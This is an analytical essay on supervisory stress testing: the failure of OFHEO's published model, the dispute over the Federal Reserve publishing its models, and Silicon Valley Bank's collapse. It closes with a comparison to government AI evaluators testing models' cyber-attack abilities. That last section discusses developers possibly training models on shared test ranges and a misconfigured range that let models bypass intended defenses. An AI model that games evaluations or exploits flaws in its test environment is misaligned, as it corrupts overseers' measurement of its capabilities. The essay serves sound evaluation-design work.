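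In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of OFHEO's test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. The law required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe credit losses and interest rate changes, plus 30 percent for other risks. OFHEO printed the scenarios, equations and coefficients in the *Federal Register*, and the requirement took effect in 2002. That year, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

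While the test was in force, both companies reported far more capital than it required. On 6 September 2008 the government deemed them insolvent and took control of them. The rescue cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

OFHEO estimated its equations on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them. Even with perfect knowledge of future house prices and interest rates, the equations would have predicted at the end of 2007 that about 0.5 percent of the companies' mortgages would default over the next two years. About 2 percent defaulted, and defaults during the crisis were four to five times the forecasts.

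The old equations were especially wrong about borrowers with small down payments. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90 percent of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60 percent. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

Frame and colleagues then calculated how much capital the companies would have needed, as a share of these mortgages, if OFHEO had kept its model up to date. The legal minimum for mortgage guarantees was 0.45 percent, regardless of the test result.

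| Model | When the need first exceeded the legal minimum | Capital needed when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's published model | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Same model, re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated model with extra data, such as credit scores and local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.70% |

The scenario was also mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would rise by 2 percent over the first ten quarters and then fall 11 percent from their peak. The actual fall was almost 18 percent and began at once. A test using the actual path of prices and the best of the three models would have revealed the shortfall by the end of 2006.

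Even with a better model, the test would have given a late warning because it covered only existing loans. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them.

The experience of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is stronger evidence that published models can become outdated than that companies will game them. Frame and colleagues found that the companies loosened their lending standards only modestly, and most of the increase in risk came from falling house prices. They suggest that OFHEO may not have updated the model partly because changing a fully published rule was cumbersome. But OFHEO made technical amendments to the rule in 2006, so change was possible, and a secret model can also go years without an update.

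Publication let outsiders find the fault, although the detailed reconstruction came only after the collapse. Anyone with suitable mortgage data could have run the same comparison in 2005. The companies had little reason to, because the old model required less capital than an updated one would have.

In 2025 the Federal Reserve asked whether it should also write its models into its regulations. That would bring its system closer to OFHEO's, because every new coefficient would require amending the rule. Under the approach it adopted, the Federal Reserve seeks comment only on material changes, so the definition of "material" will partly determine how quickly the models can change. If the banks succeed in having every change put out for comment, the models will be more likely to become outdated.

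### Barr's objections

Barr, who voted against the rule, expects banks to buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to use hedges that reduce losses in the test but that they could not keep in place during a real crisis. Suppose the official models project a 5 percent loss on a type of loan, and a bank's own analysis projects 9 percent. If the bank moves $10 billion from safe assets into these loans, its official projected loss rises by $500 million, but by its own estimate the increase is $900 million.

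Bowman answers that publication will give the public more assurance that stress losses and capital requirements reflect the risks banks take. This depends on someone pointing out that the 5 percent is too low, but the bank that knows this profits from the mistake. In its 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve accepted that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much, according to Barr.

Barr also predicted that having to publish the models, take comments and respond every year would make the models slow to change, especially with the Federal Reserve's existing staff. When the governors froze capital buffers until 2027, he cited this as proof that it was already happening (Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). The freeze is weak evidence, because it came from moving to a new system and need not recur. OFHEO's experience gives more reason to worry, although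 its system had no yearly review to prompt an update.

His third objection is that one-sided comments from banks will make the models more lenient over time. The Federal Reserve expects its overhaul to leave total requirements about the same, but that estimate applies only to the start and doesn't account for ten years of comments. The Fed could counter the drift by publishing, alongside the banks' complaints, the cases where its own validators find that the models underestimate losses.

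Barr also fears that banks will put less effort into their own risk management and manage to the Federal Reserve's models instead. Leitner and Williams's theory partly supports him. In their model, a bank that has to pay to learn an asset's true value does so only when the supervisor's model is secret. But secrecy can also waste effort, because a bank may spend money predicting the official result instead of measuring its risks. Banks were accused of mimicking the official results as early as 2013, so imitation did not begin with publication, though publication makes it easier.

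Finally, publication is hard to reverse. Supporters of publication have no good reply to Barr's argument that the Federal Reserve should have asked for comments on whether to disclose the models before it released them, since it cannot "un-disclose" them until it changes them materially.

### The case for publication

Supporters of publication have the strongest evidence for their claim that it helps correct errors. When the governors froze the buffers, Bowman said that waiting for public feedback would let the Federal Reserve fix deficiencies in its models first (Federal Reserve, 2026). The banks had already raised a plausible case of double counting in their comments. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec adds that confidentiality prevents independent checks of accuracy, and he uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate secret models can misallocate banks' resources.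 Even if the models are published, though, outsiders can't check them fully without the confidential loan records.

Publication also helps banks plan. A bank deciding whether to buy a $20 billion credit card business can now estimate how much the purchase would add to its buffer, whereas before it might have found out a year later. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association say this will make capital planning more prudent (鲍). But management buffers would shrink, as Barr expects. This matters most if the official models are wrong, because the extra capital protects the bank against the models' errors.

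The Federal Reserve also argued that openness would increase public confidence in the test's fairness. Secrecy may have favored large banks, which can afford staff to work out the official models from past results. But the largest banks are also better able to exploit published formulas, because they have the most traders and analysts.

The Federal Reserve also argues that publishing its models could help investors and credit rating agencies assess a bank's risks. They can learn from the models which kinds of lending the Federal Reserve considers dangerous, but they cannot rerun the test for a particular bank, so they gain less than the banks do.

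The banks also made a legal argument for publication in their lawsuit, which Guynn's *Dynamism and transparency in stress testing* broadens into one about legitimacy. He warns that unchecked secrecy will undermine confidence in supervision and eventually the Federal Reserve's independence. He would allow secrecy only to prevent a specific, serious and immediate harm, such as a financial panic, or to encourage firms to share proprietary information. Preventing gaming would rarely meet this standard, because the damage from gaming builds up slowly. But even if the law requires publication, that doesn't settle whether the law is wise, and Congress could exempt the models if it thought gaming was the greater danger.

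On balance, there is a strong case for letting outsiders inspect the models, but a weaker one for showing banks every coefficient before they choose their loans.

### Ways to limit gaming

One remedy is to publish the models and keep the scenario secret until the banks' balance sheets are fixed. A bank that knows how the models respond to house prices and interest rates would still have to guess which will fall furthest in the scenario. The Federal Reserve published the draft 2026 scenarios two months before the date it measured balance sheets. If it moves that date to 30 September, as it proposed, and publishes each draft afterward, banks cannot rearrange that year's balance sheet to suit the draft.

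The surprise would be limited, though, because the guides for writing scenarios make the main features easy to predict. It also wouldn't help with loans whose losses the models underestimate in every recession. If a model projects losses of 8 percent in a deep recession when actual losses would be 14 percent, and 4 percent in a milder one when they would be 7 percent, a bank gains from making these loans under either scenario.

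Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* points out that authorities can adjust scenarios to maintain a chosen level of resilience. A harsher scenario could make up for the average effect of gaming, but it would shift the burden onto honest banks. Suppose two banks would each lose 4 points of capital under stress, but one games the test so that its projected loss is only 3. A scenario harsh enough to raise both projected losses by a seventh would bring their total back to 8 points, with 4.6 for the honest bank and 3.4 for the other.

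The Federal Reserve could instead release each model a year or two after using it. Outsiders could then check the model and criticize it publicly, and banks could not be sure that the old formulas still applied. But the delay protects the test only if the models change a lot between releases. The Federal Reserve tries to keep them stable to avoid jumps in requirements, so banks could use last year's formulas to predict this year's result. Delayed release would also conflict with the new rule, which lets the public comment on material changes before the Federal Reserve uses them, and it could revive the banks' legal complaint.

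A third option is to run an unpublished test alongside the published one. The public models would set capital requirements, and supervisors would use other models and unusual scenarios to look for weaknesses. If a bank did well on the published test and badly on the unpublished one, examiners would ask why. The unpublished test would only help decide which banks to examine, so it would carry less legal risk than a secret model that sets capital requirements.

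Running a hidden test alongside the published one takes more staff, and the hidden test would need its own team and assumptions to avoid sharing the published test's errors. Deciding how to respond to a bad result is harder. A bank can ignore a finding that has no consequences, but if supervisors routinely demanded more capital because of the hidden test, banks would again face a secret requirement. Supervisors would have to confirm the weakness by examining the bank's loans and act on that evidence. This takes longer than applying a formula, but of the three remedies, the hidden test does the most to detect loans that the published models misjudge while keeping the benefits of public comment.

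### Evidence of gaming from 2027

To detect gaming, researchers would need to look at what banks do with their portfolios. A fall in banks' buffers would not be enough evidence, because the Federal Reserve is changing its models, scenarios and method of calculation at about the same time.

The clearest place to start is lending whose official loss rates look too low, for example compared with the banks' own projections. Suppose that after October 2025 such loans rise from 10 to 14 percent of lending at tested banks, and from 10 to 11 percent at similar untested banks. The extra 3 points would suggest that tested banks are responding to the models, although those banks are also larger and face other rule changes. A similar shift at most of the tested banks would also show the growing concentration that Barr fears, even if no bank intended to game the test.

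A cluster of loans just below a threshold in the formulas would be another clue. OFHEO's model grouped mortgages by the loan's share of the house's value, in bands such as 75 to 80 percent and 80 to 90 percent. With a published model like that, a bank could lower its projected losses by making more loans just below a boundary. Many mortgages are already at exactly 80 percent for other reasons, so only a change after publication would count as evidence.

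Banks could also make their accounts look safer for the measurement date. The Federal Reserve can use the monthly loan reports to check whether risky loans disappear in September and return in October. For hedges and trading positions, it would have to request figures for other dates. The detailed reports are confidential, so the Federal Reserve would need to publish the results of these checks for outsiders to see them.

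Moving away from an asset is not gaming if the model is right about the risk, since capital requirements are supposed to discourage dangerous lending. If banks are gaming the official models, the loans they move into should later perform worse than those models imply. Early missed payments could provide some evidence within a year or two, but losses in a deep recession would provide much stronger evidence.

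Barr's prediction about public comments can be checked without waiting for a recession. Each year the Federal Reserve could report how much each accepted comment raised or lowered required capital. If nearly all of these comments lowered it for several years in a row, and the validators' own corrections did not offset these reductions, the drift he predicted would be visible.

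## What the tests missed at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the supervisory stress test when it failed in March 2023. It would probably have passed, because the test did not measure its main risks.

### The failure

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, as clients deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of this money into long-dated, government-backed mortgage bonds, which carry almost no risk of default. By the end of 2022, securities made up 55 percent of its assets, compared with 25 percent at other large banks, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review.

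Long-dated bonds lose value when interest rates rise. The bank's largest group of bonds, carried at about $91 billion, had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6.2 percent, or $5.6 billion. A rise of two and a half points would cut it by about $14 billion, as much as the bank's entire CET1 capital. The three-month Treasury rate rose from 0.4 percent in March 2022 to nearly 5 percent a year later (CU Times, 2023), but long-term rates rose less.

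Higher rates also slowed investment in start-ups, so clients began to draw down their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, for a total of about 85 percent of its deposits. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in 2008, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of 10 March.

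### Past the threshold but not yet tested

Before 2018, a bank holding company became subject to annual supervisory stress tests once its assets averaged $50 billion. The 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules put most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion in Category IV.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company crossed $100 billion in average assets in June 2021, but a transition rule delayed the testing requirement until January 2023. As a Category IV bank, it would have been tested in even-numbered years, starting in 2024. Its first stress capital buffer would have taken effect that October, 19 months after the bank failed. Under the old rules, the Federal Reserve would have tested it in 2020 and every year afterward. The bank had also stopped running its own stress tests, which were required from 2014 to 2018.

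The company had been filing the FR Y-14 reports since 2021, so a lack of data did not cause the delay. Transition periods give a growing bank time to prepare, but this one's assets grew by 271 percent in the three years to the end of 2021. The gap remains for other banks, such as First Citizens, which bought much of the failed bank in March 2023.

### Scenarios with falling rates

Earlier testing would have helped only if the scenario had included rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve published a baseline and a severely adverse scenario for that year's test in February 2022, and neither included the rise in rates that followed, according to Fortune (2023). The official scenarios mostly combined loan losses with falling rates, according to Bank Director's *Bank Failures Reveal Stress Testing Gaps*.

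Regulators had advised banks, in guidance quoted in bankregblog's *Assorted Thoughts on SVB*, that when rates are already low they can put less weight on large falls and should test more and bigger rises. Short-term rates were close to zero in early 2022, so the official scenario went against advice that supervisors expected banks to follow. The Federal Reserve also moved inflation and rising rates from the "watch list" to the "top risks" in its own risk monitoring, according to *Additional Topics*, another chapter of its review.

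### Bond losses outside the capital ratio

Even a scenario with sharply rising interest rates would have left most of Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses out of its CET1 ratio. Banks classify most bonds outside their trading books as either "available-for-sale," which they report at market value, or "held-to-maturity," which they intend to keep until the borrower repays and report at roughly what they paid. About 78 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's securities were held-to-maturity, and unrealized losses on those bonds do not reduce any bank's CET1 capital.

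Banks in Silicon Valley Bank's regulatory class could also leave unrealized losses on available-for-sale bonds out of their capital, and it did. The Federal Reserve calculated that including those losses would have cut its CET1 ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the 7 percent it needed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that this choice existed before the 2018 law. But the old rules denied it to banks with at least $10 billion of foreign exposure, a level Silicon Valley Bank reached in 2020. Those rules would have required it to count the losses, though the Federal Reserve acknowledges that the bank might have kept its foreign business smaller to avoid this.

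### Would the bank have passed?

Silicon Valley Bank would probably have passed the 2022 test easily, according to a rough estimate by Mises Wire, an opinion site that favors free markets. The site based this on the bank's Tier 1 capital ratio of 14.9 percent and on its holding more bonds and fewer loans than most banks. The 33 tested banks together had a ratio of 14.1 percent, which fell to 11.4 percent in the severe scenario. A banking analyst cited by the NZ Herald thought Silicon Valley Bank would have passed the 2023 test too.

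Neither estimate comes from running the official models, but simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. The bank had about $113 billion of risk-weighted assets, so it would have had to lose about $8.6 billion for its CET1 ratio to fall from 12.1 percent to the 4.5 percent minimum. Even if it earned nothing over nine quarters, that would have required losing nearly 12 percent of its roughly $74 billion of loans. Its loans to young companies may have been riskier than average, so it could have failed the test, but because of loan losses rather than the bonds.

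The bank might have passed even a test with rising rates. Its own models projected that higher rates would increase its interest income, and the capital ratio ignored its unrealized bond losses. To expose the bank's weakness, a test would have needed rising rates, realistic assumptions about what the bank would pay to keep its deposits, and a measure of capital that counted losses on all its bonds.

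### Capital and the speed of a run

A stress test projects capital over nine quarters, while Silicon Valley Bank's depositors left in two days. Suppose a bank buys $100 of bonds with $90 of deposits and $10 of equity, and the bonds now sell for $85. If the depositors stay, the bank collects $100 when the bonds mature and can repay everyone. If they all leave today, it must sell the bonds for $85 and is $5 short of what it owes them. The first to leave get all their money, so even a depositor who trusts the bank has a reason to run when others might.

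The Federal Reserve has a separate rule for this risk, the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the net outflows the rule assumes over 30 stressful days. Silicon Valley Bank was not yet subject to it. Using the bank's confidential monthly reports, the Federal Reserve estimated that in February 2023 the bank would have met the reduced version for the smaller of the large banks, with a ratio of about 103 percent, but failed the full version, with 83 percent. The Bank Policy Institute had found that the bank would have passed a liquidity test with "flying colors", according to CU Times.

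The full rule would have required about $14 billion more in liquid assets that month. Based on the shortfall and the ratio, the rule assumed outflows of roughly $80 billion over 30 days, but customers withdrew or were expected to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. Meeting the rule would have helped and might have led the bank to hold safer assets, but the required liquid assets would not have covered a run of this size.

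The bank also had trouble turning its assets into cash. In 2022 it did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral, and it could not move its bonds there quickly. If it had sold any of its held-to-maturity bonds, accounting rules would generally have required it to report the whole group at market value.

### How the bank changed its own models

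Silicon Valley Bank had internal warnings about its interest rate risk and its liquidity. In both cases, the bank changed its models' assumptions so that the reported problem shrank, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

One of Silicon Valley Bank's measures of interest rate risk estimated how a change in rates would affect the present value of its assets minus its liabilities. The bank had exceeded its limit on this measure on and off since 2017. The estimate depends heavily on how long the bank expects depositors to stay, because low-interest deposits are worth more when market rates are high.

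In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, based on a study by a consultant and its own staff. This reduced the bank's estimated losses from rising rates. Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds with a duration of six years and $90 of deposits. If rates rise by one point, the bonds lose $6. If the bank treats its deposits as three-year funding, the value of what it owes falls by $2.70, so its net loss is $3.30. If it treats them as five-year funding, the net loss is $1.50. The Federal Reserve called Silicon Valley Bank's change poorly supported, because the deposits had arrived recently and rising rates usually make customers move their money sooner. From March to July 2022, the bank also removed hedges against rising rates, because it was more worried about losing income if rates fell.

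The other change was to the bank's own liquidity stress test. From July 2022 the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days in the test. It was about $18 billion short at the end of August, and a 90-day version showed a gap of about $23 billion a month later. In October it adopted milder assumptions about customers drawing on credit lines and about cash needs within the day, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. It also assumed that many departing depositors would wait until after the first 30 days. The Federal Reserve could not establish why managers made the October changes. Separately, the bank took steps to increase its liquidity, such as borrowing more, but the new assumptions only reduced the measured shortfall.

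Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could see the changes to its models directly, whereas Niepmann and Stebunovs had to infer European banks' changes from published results. The supervisors planned to examine the new liquidity assumptions in a 2023 review, but the bank failed before they finished. The company-run tests that the 2018 law ended would have required the bank to design scenarios for its own weaknesses, and the Federal Reserve thinks this might have helped. The bank's handling of its existing models suggests that the benefit would have depended on supervisors challenging the results.

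### Exploratory scenarios in 2023 and 2024

Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve had already decided to add an exploratory market shock, with higher inflation and rising rates, to its 2023 stress test. The shock applied only to the trading books of the eight largest banks, and the results did not affect their capital requirements. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were on bonds outside a trading book, so Quartz overstated the result when it reported that the eight banks were protected from the conditions that caused Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. The main 2023 scenario still assumed falling rates, as Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* points out.

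The 2024 exploratory scenarios came closer to testing this problem. In two of them, banks suddenly had to pay more for a large share of their deposits while interest rates rose. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell by 2.7 percentage points in the version with a severe recession and by 1.1 points in the version with a moderate one. The larger drop almost matched the 2.8 points in that year's main test, although the cause was different. Two other scenarios included the failure of five large hedge funds and cost the largest banks between $70 billion and $85 billion.

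In these exercises, banks paid more to keep their deposits instead of losing them within hours, so a funding problem became a loss of income. The Federal Reserve also published only combined results, so outsiders could not see whether one bank was much weaker than the rest.

The Federal Reserve's February 2026 document on that year's scenarios includes a baseline, a severely adverse scenario, a market shock and a counterparty default, but no exploratory scenario. Rates fall again in the severe scenario. The second market shock in the September 2026 rules could include rising rates, but only for trading books. The announced changes don't make exploratory scenarios a regular part of the tests. In October 2025 Barr said that the rules on interest rate risk needed more work (Xiao, 2025, *Interest rate risk rules need more work, says Fed's Barr*).

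The Federal Reserve could still run exploratory scenarios outside the buffer calculation, which would avoid some of the rigidity that critics fear from a published test.

### What examiners already knew

Defenders of the existing test can argue that ordinary supervision should have caught the problem, and the record largely supports them. In a November 2021 letter, which the Federal Reserve (2023) later released, examiners told the bank that its liquidity risk management fell below their expectations, its stress scenario was too mild and its deposit assumptions were unsuitable. Examiners also noticed the breaches of the interest rate limit in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on interest rate risk until November 2022. In a February 2023 briefing to the Federal Reserve's governors, staff named the bank as an example of a large firm with serious safety risks.

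Supervisors had the information but acted slowly. They rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory in August 2022, despite the earlier findings, and called its 30-day shortfall "operational" instead of treating it as a breach of the rules. They postponed an in-depth review of interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023. They took more than seven months to prepare an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

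Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that supervisors were assertive enough but focused more on compliance and governance processes than on the risks that destroyed the bank. Rosengren and Comati argue in *Failure of SVB Oversight* that US supervisors more generally act aggressively once risks have turned into losses, not when a bank first takes them. Federal Reserve staff told the Federal Reserve's own reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of heavy regulation, objects that the review puts too much blame on the 2018 reform and too little on inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate increases.

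A stress test can make up for some of this hesitation, because a bad result raises a bank's capital requirement without a debate over whether the evidence is strong enough. But this works only for risks that the scenario and the capital measure include. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says that tougher requirements "may not have prevented" the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. A pass in the 2022 test could even have done harm, because supervisors were already treating the bank's strong reported earnings as a reason to wait.

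## What government AI evaluators can and cannot copy

Several governments now test advanced AI models themselves instead of relying on the developers' reports, much as the Federal Reserve projects banks' losses itself instead of accepting the banks' figures. AI evaluators could copy parts of the Federal Reserve's design, such as running the same test on every firm. But most AI evaluators have none of the Federal Reserve's legal powers, decades of loss records or single measure of safety.

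### Who tests AI models

The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It is a directorate of a government department and often tests models before launch, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Developers give it access voluntarily. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two US developers would not let AISI test their new models. In December, AISI published tests of two OpenAI models, which suggests that OpenAI had not completely cut off AISI's access.

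The US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report published by América TeVé. CAISSI has no permanent director, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

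CAISI's staff were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the center's findings, while others think the closer connection could bring it influence and money. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not disclose the document, its measures or its starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It still had not released the framework in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

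The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Commission normally starts by demanding documents, and it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It sent its first requests in late August.

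The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By comparison, more than 150 people worked on the 2009 assessment of 19 US banks, according to Bernanke.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model it considered too powerful for general release. The company said the model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws that others had overlooked, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Governments wanted an independent check, and AISI had early access to the model, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

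AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, the capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It ran the test ten times.

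Mythos Preview took over the network in three of the ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the three successful attempts count as 32 steps each, the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the attempts it finished.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model would succeed. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even a 30 percent rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, who would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

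But the range had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts. On a real network, a failed attempt might warn the victim. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office systems in that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

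AISI's test only partly checked Anthropic's claim. Anthropic emphasized finding unknown flaws in real software, while AISI mainly measured whether the model could carry an attack through a network built to be vulnerable. AISI confirmed that the model was a clear step up from earlier ones and reported limits that the company's headline claim lacked. Because the two accounts cover different tasks, comparing them doesn't give a measurable gap like the one between Citi's and the Federal Reserve's loss rates on commercial property.

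The Federal Reserve can make that comparison because the banks run its scenario. An AI evaluator could give developers a range to run themselves, but a developer might then train its next model on it. It would be safer to share one range and keep another secret. If a model did much better on the shared range than on a secret one of similar difficulty, the evaluator would have reason to suspect that the model had been trained on the shared one.

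### Tests that became too easy within months

A month after the first evaluation, AISI tested a newer version of the model (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In December it published results on a much harder cyber range, "Zero Energy" (Help Net Security, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

| Range | Model and date of results | Successful runs |
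|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Every completed run |

The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. Two sets of ten runs by an unchanged model with a 45 percent success rate would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is stronger evidence.

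AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Its defenses included encrypted internal traffic and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The models started without login credentials and had to gain control of the part of the network that held the company's research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

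Both Astra models now always succeed on Zero Energy, so their success rate cannot show which is more capable, or whether the next model is better. AISI can still compare the time and cost of each run. The Federal Reserve doesn't have this problem, because capital ratios can still differ between banks however strong the banks become.

### Comparing the two systems

| | Federal Reserve | Government AI evaluators |
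|---|---|---|
| What the firm provides | Detailed data on its loans and trading, by law | The model itself, voluntarily in the UK and US |
| Who takes the test | Every bank above a size threshold | Mostly models whose developers agree |
| Checks on the method | Separate validators, government auditors, public comment | At AISI, outside experts on some tests, published caveats and incident reports |
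| Consequence of a bad result | A higher capital requirement, from a formula | None that is automatic; possible fines and restrictions in the EU |

The Federal Reserve builds its own stress test models and needs only data from large banks, which they must report on the FR Y-14 forms even if the results might hurt them. An AI evaluator builds its own tests but needs the developer's model to run them on, preferably with safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Developers in the UK and US can refuse this access, and those with the most worrying models have the strongest reason to.

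An evaluator can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download and run them. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an evaluator without access to closed models would still learn within about half a year roughly what today's best ones can do. That would help it advise companies on their defenses, but would come too late to influence the closed models' release.

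Legal powers don't guarantee access either. The EU took months to test Mythos because of US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*, and an EU official said this could happen again. The Federal Reserve rarely faces this obstacle, because even foreign banks hold the relevant loans through US companies that the Fed supervises.

An AI evaluator could copy the FR Y-14's regular schedule and standard format as well as its legal force. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that supervisors collect the evidence that a developer's own safety team relies on, such as logs of models' outputs and written reasoning. The evaluator could also use a standard form to ask which unreleased models a developer uses internally and what those models can access.

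Internal use matters because, as the essay argues, the most serious risks may arise when a developer uses its best models for its own research, before it sells them. A test at launch would miss that period. Four EU lawmakers say current EU rules do not apply to research, testing or development, while the Commission says it can enforce them from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market (The New Indian Express).

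**One test for all firms.** Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare new models with old ones. The test conditions also have to match. AISI found that models kept making progress as it allowed them more tokens, but it gave some older models only 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, a tenth of what Mythos Preview had. Comparing their final results would therefore exaggerate the difference between the models.

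The choice of limit can also change how models rank. On Zero Energy, a limit of $200 a run would have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures, but fewer than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The Federal Reserve made a similar choice when it assumed that every bank's balance sheet would stay about the same size during the test. Neither choice is obviously right, but fixing and publishing it lets others judge the comparison.

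The Bank of England and the UK government are considering a common test for the general-purpose models that banks use, according to The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is mulling a centralised testing regime for banking AI* (2026). Banks could then rely on one official evaluation instead of each testing the same model. But, as with a single supervisory model, a weakness that the official test missed would go unnoticed at every bank that relied on it.

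A common test can also leave out an important risk, as the Federal Reserve's scenarios left out rising interest rates before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Zero Energy network has no cloud services, although AISI says most organizations rely on them. If AISI tested every model only on networks like this, it would learn little about how well the models can attack cloud systems.

**Checks on the evaluator.** AI evaluators also make mistakes that affect their results. In AISI's Zero Energy range, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network from outside without first breaking into the machines meant to guard them. A US security company had helped AISI build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security design. AISI disclosed the error, but the models' performance is harder to interpret because they could skip part of the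 intended route.

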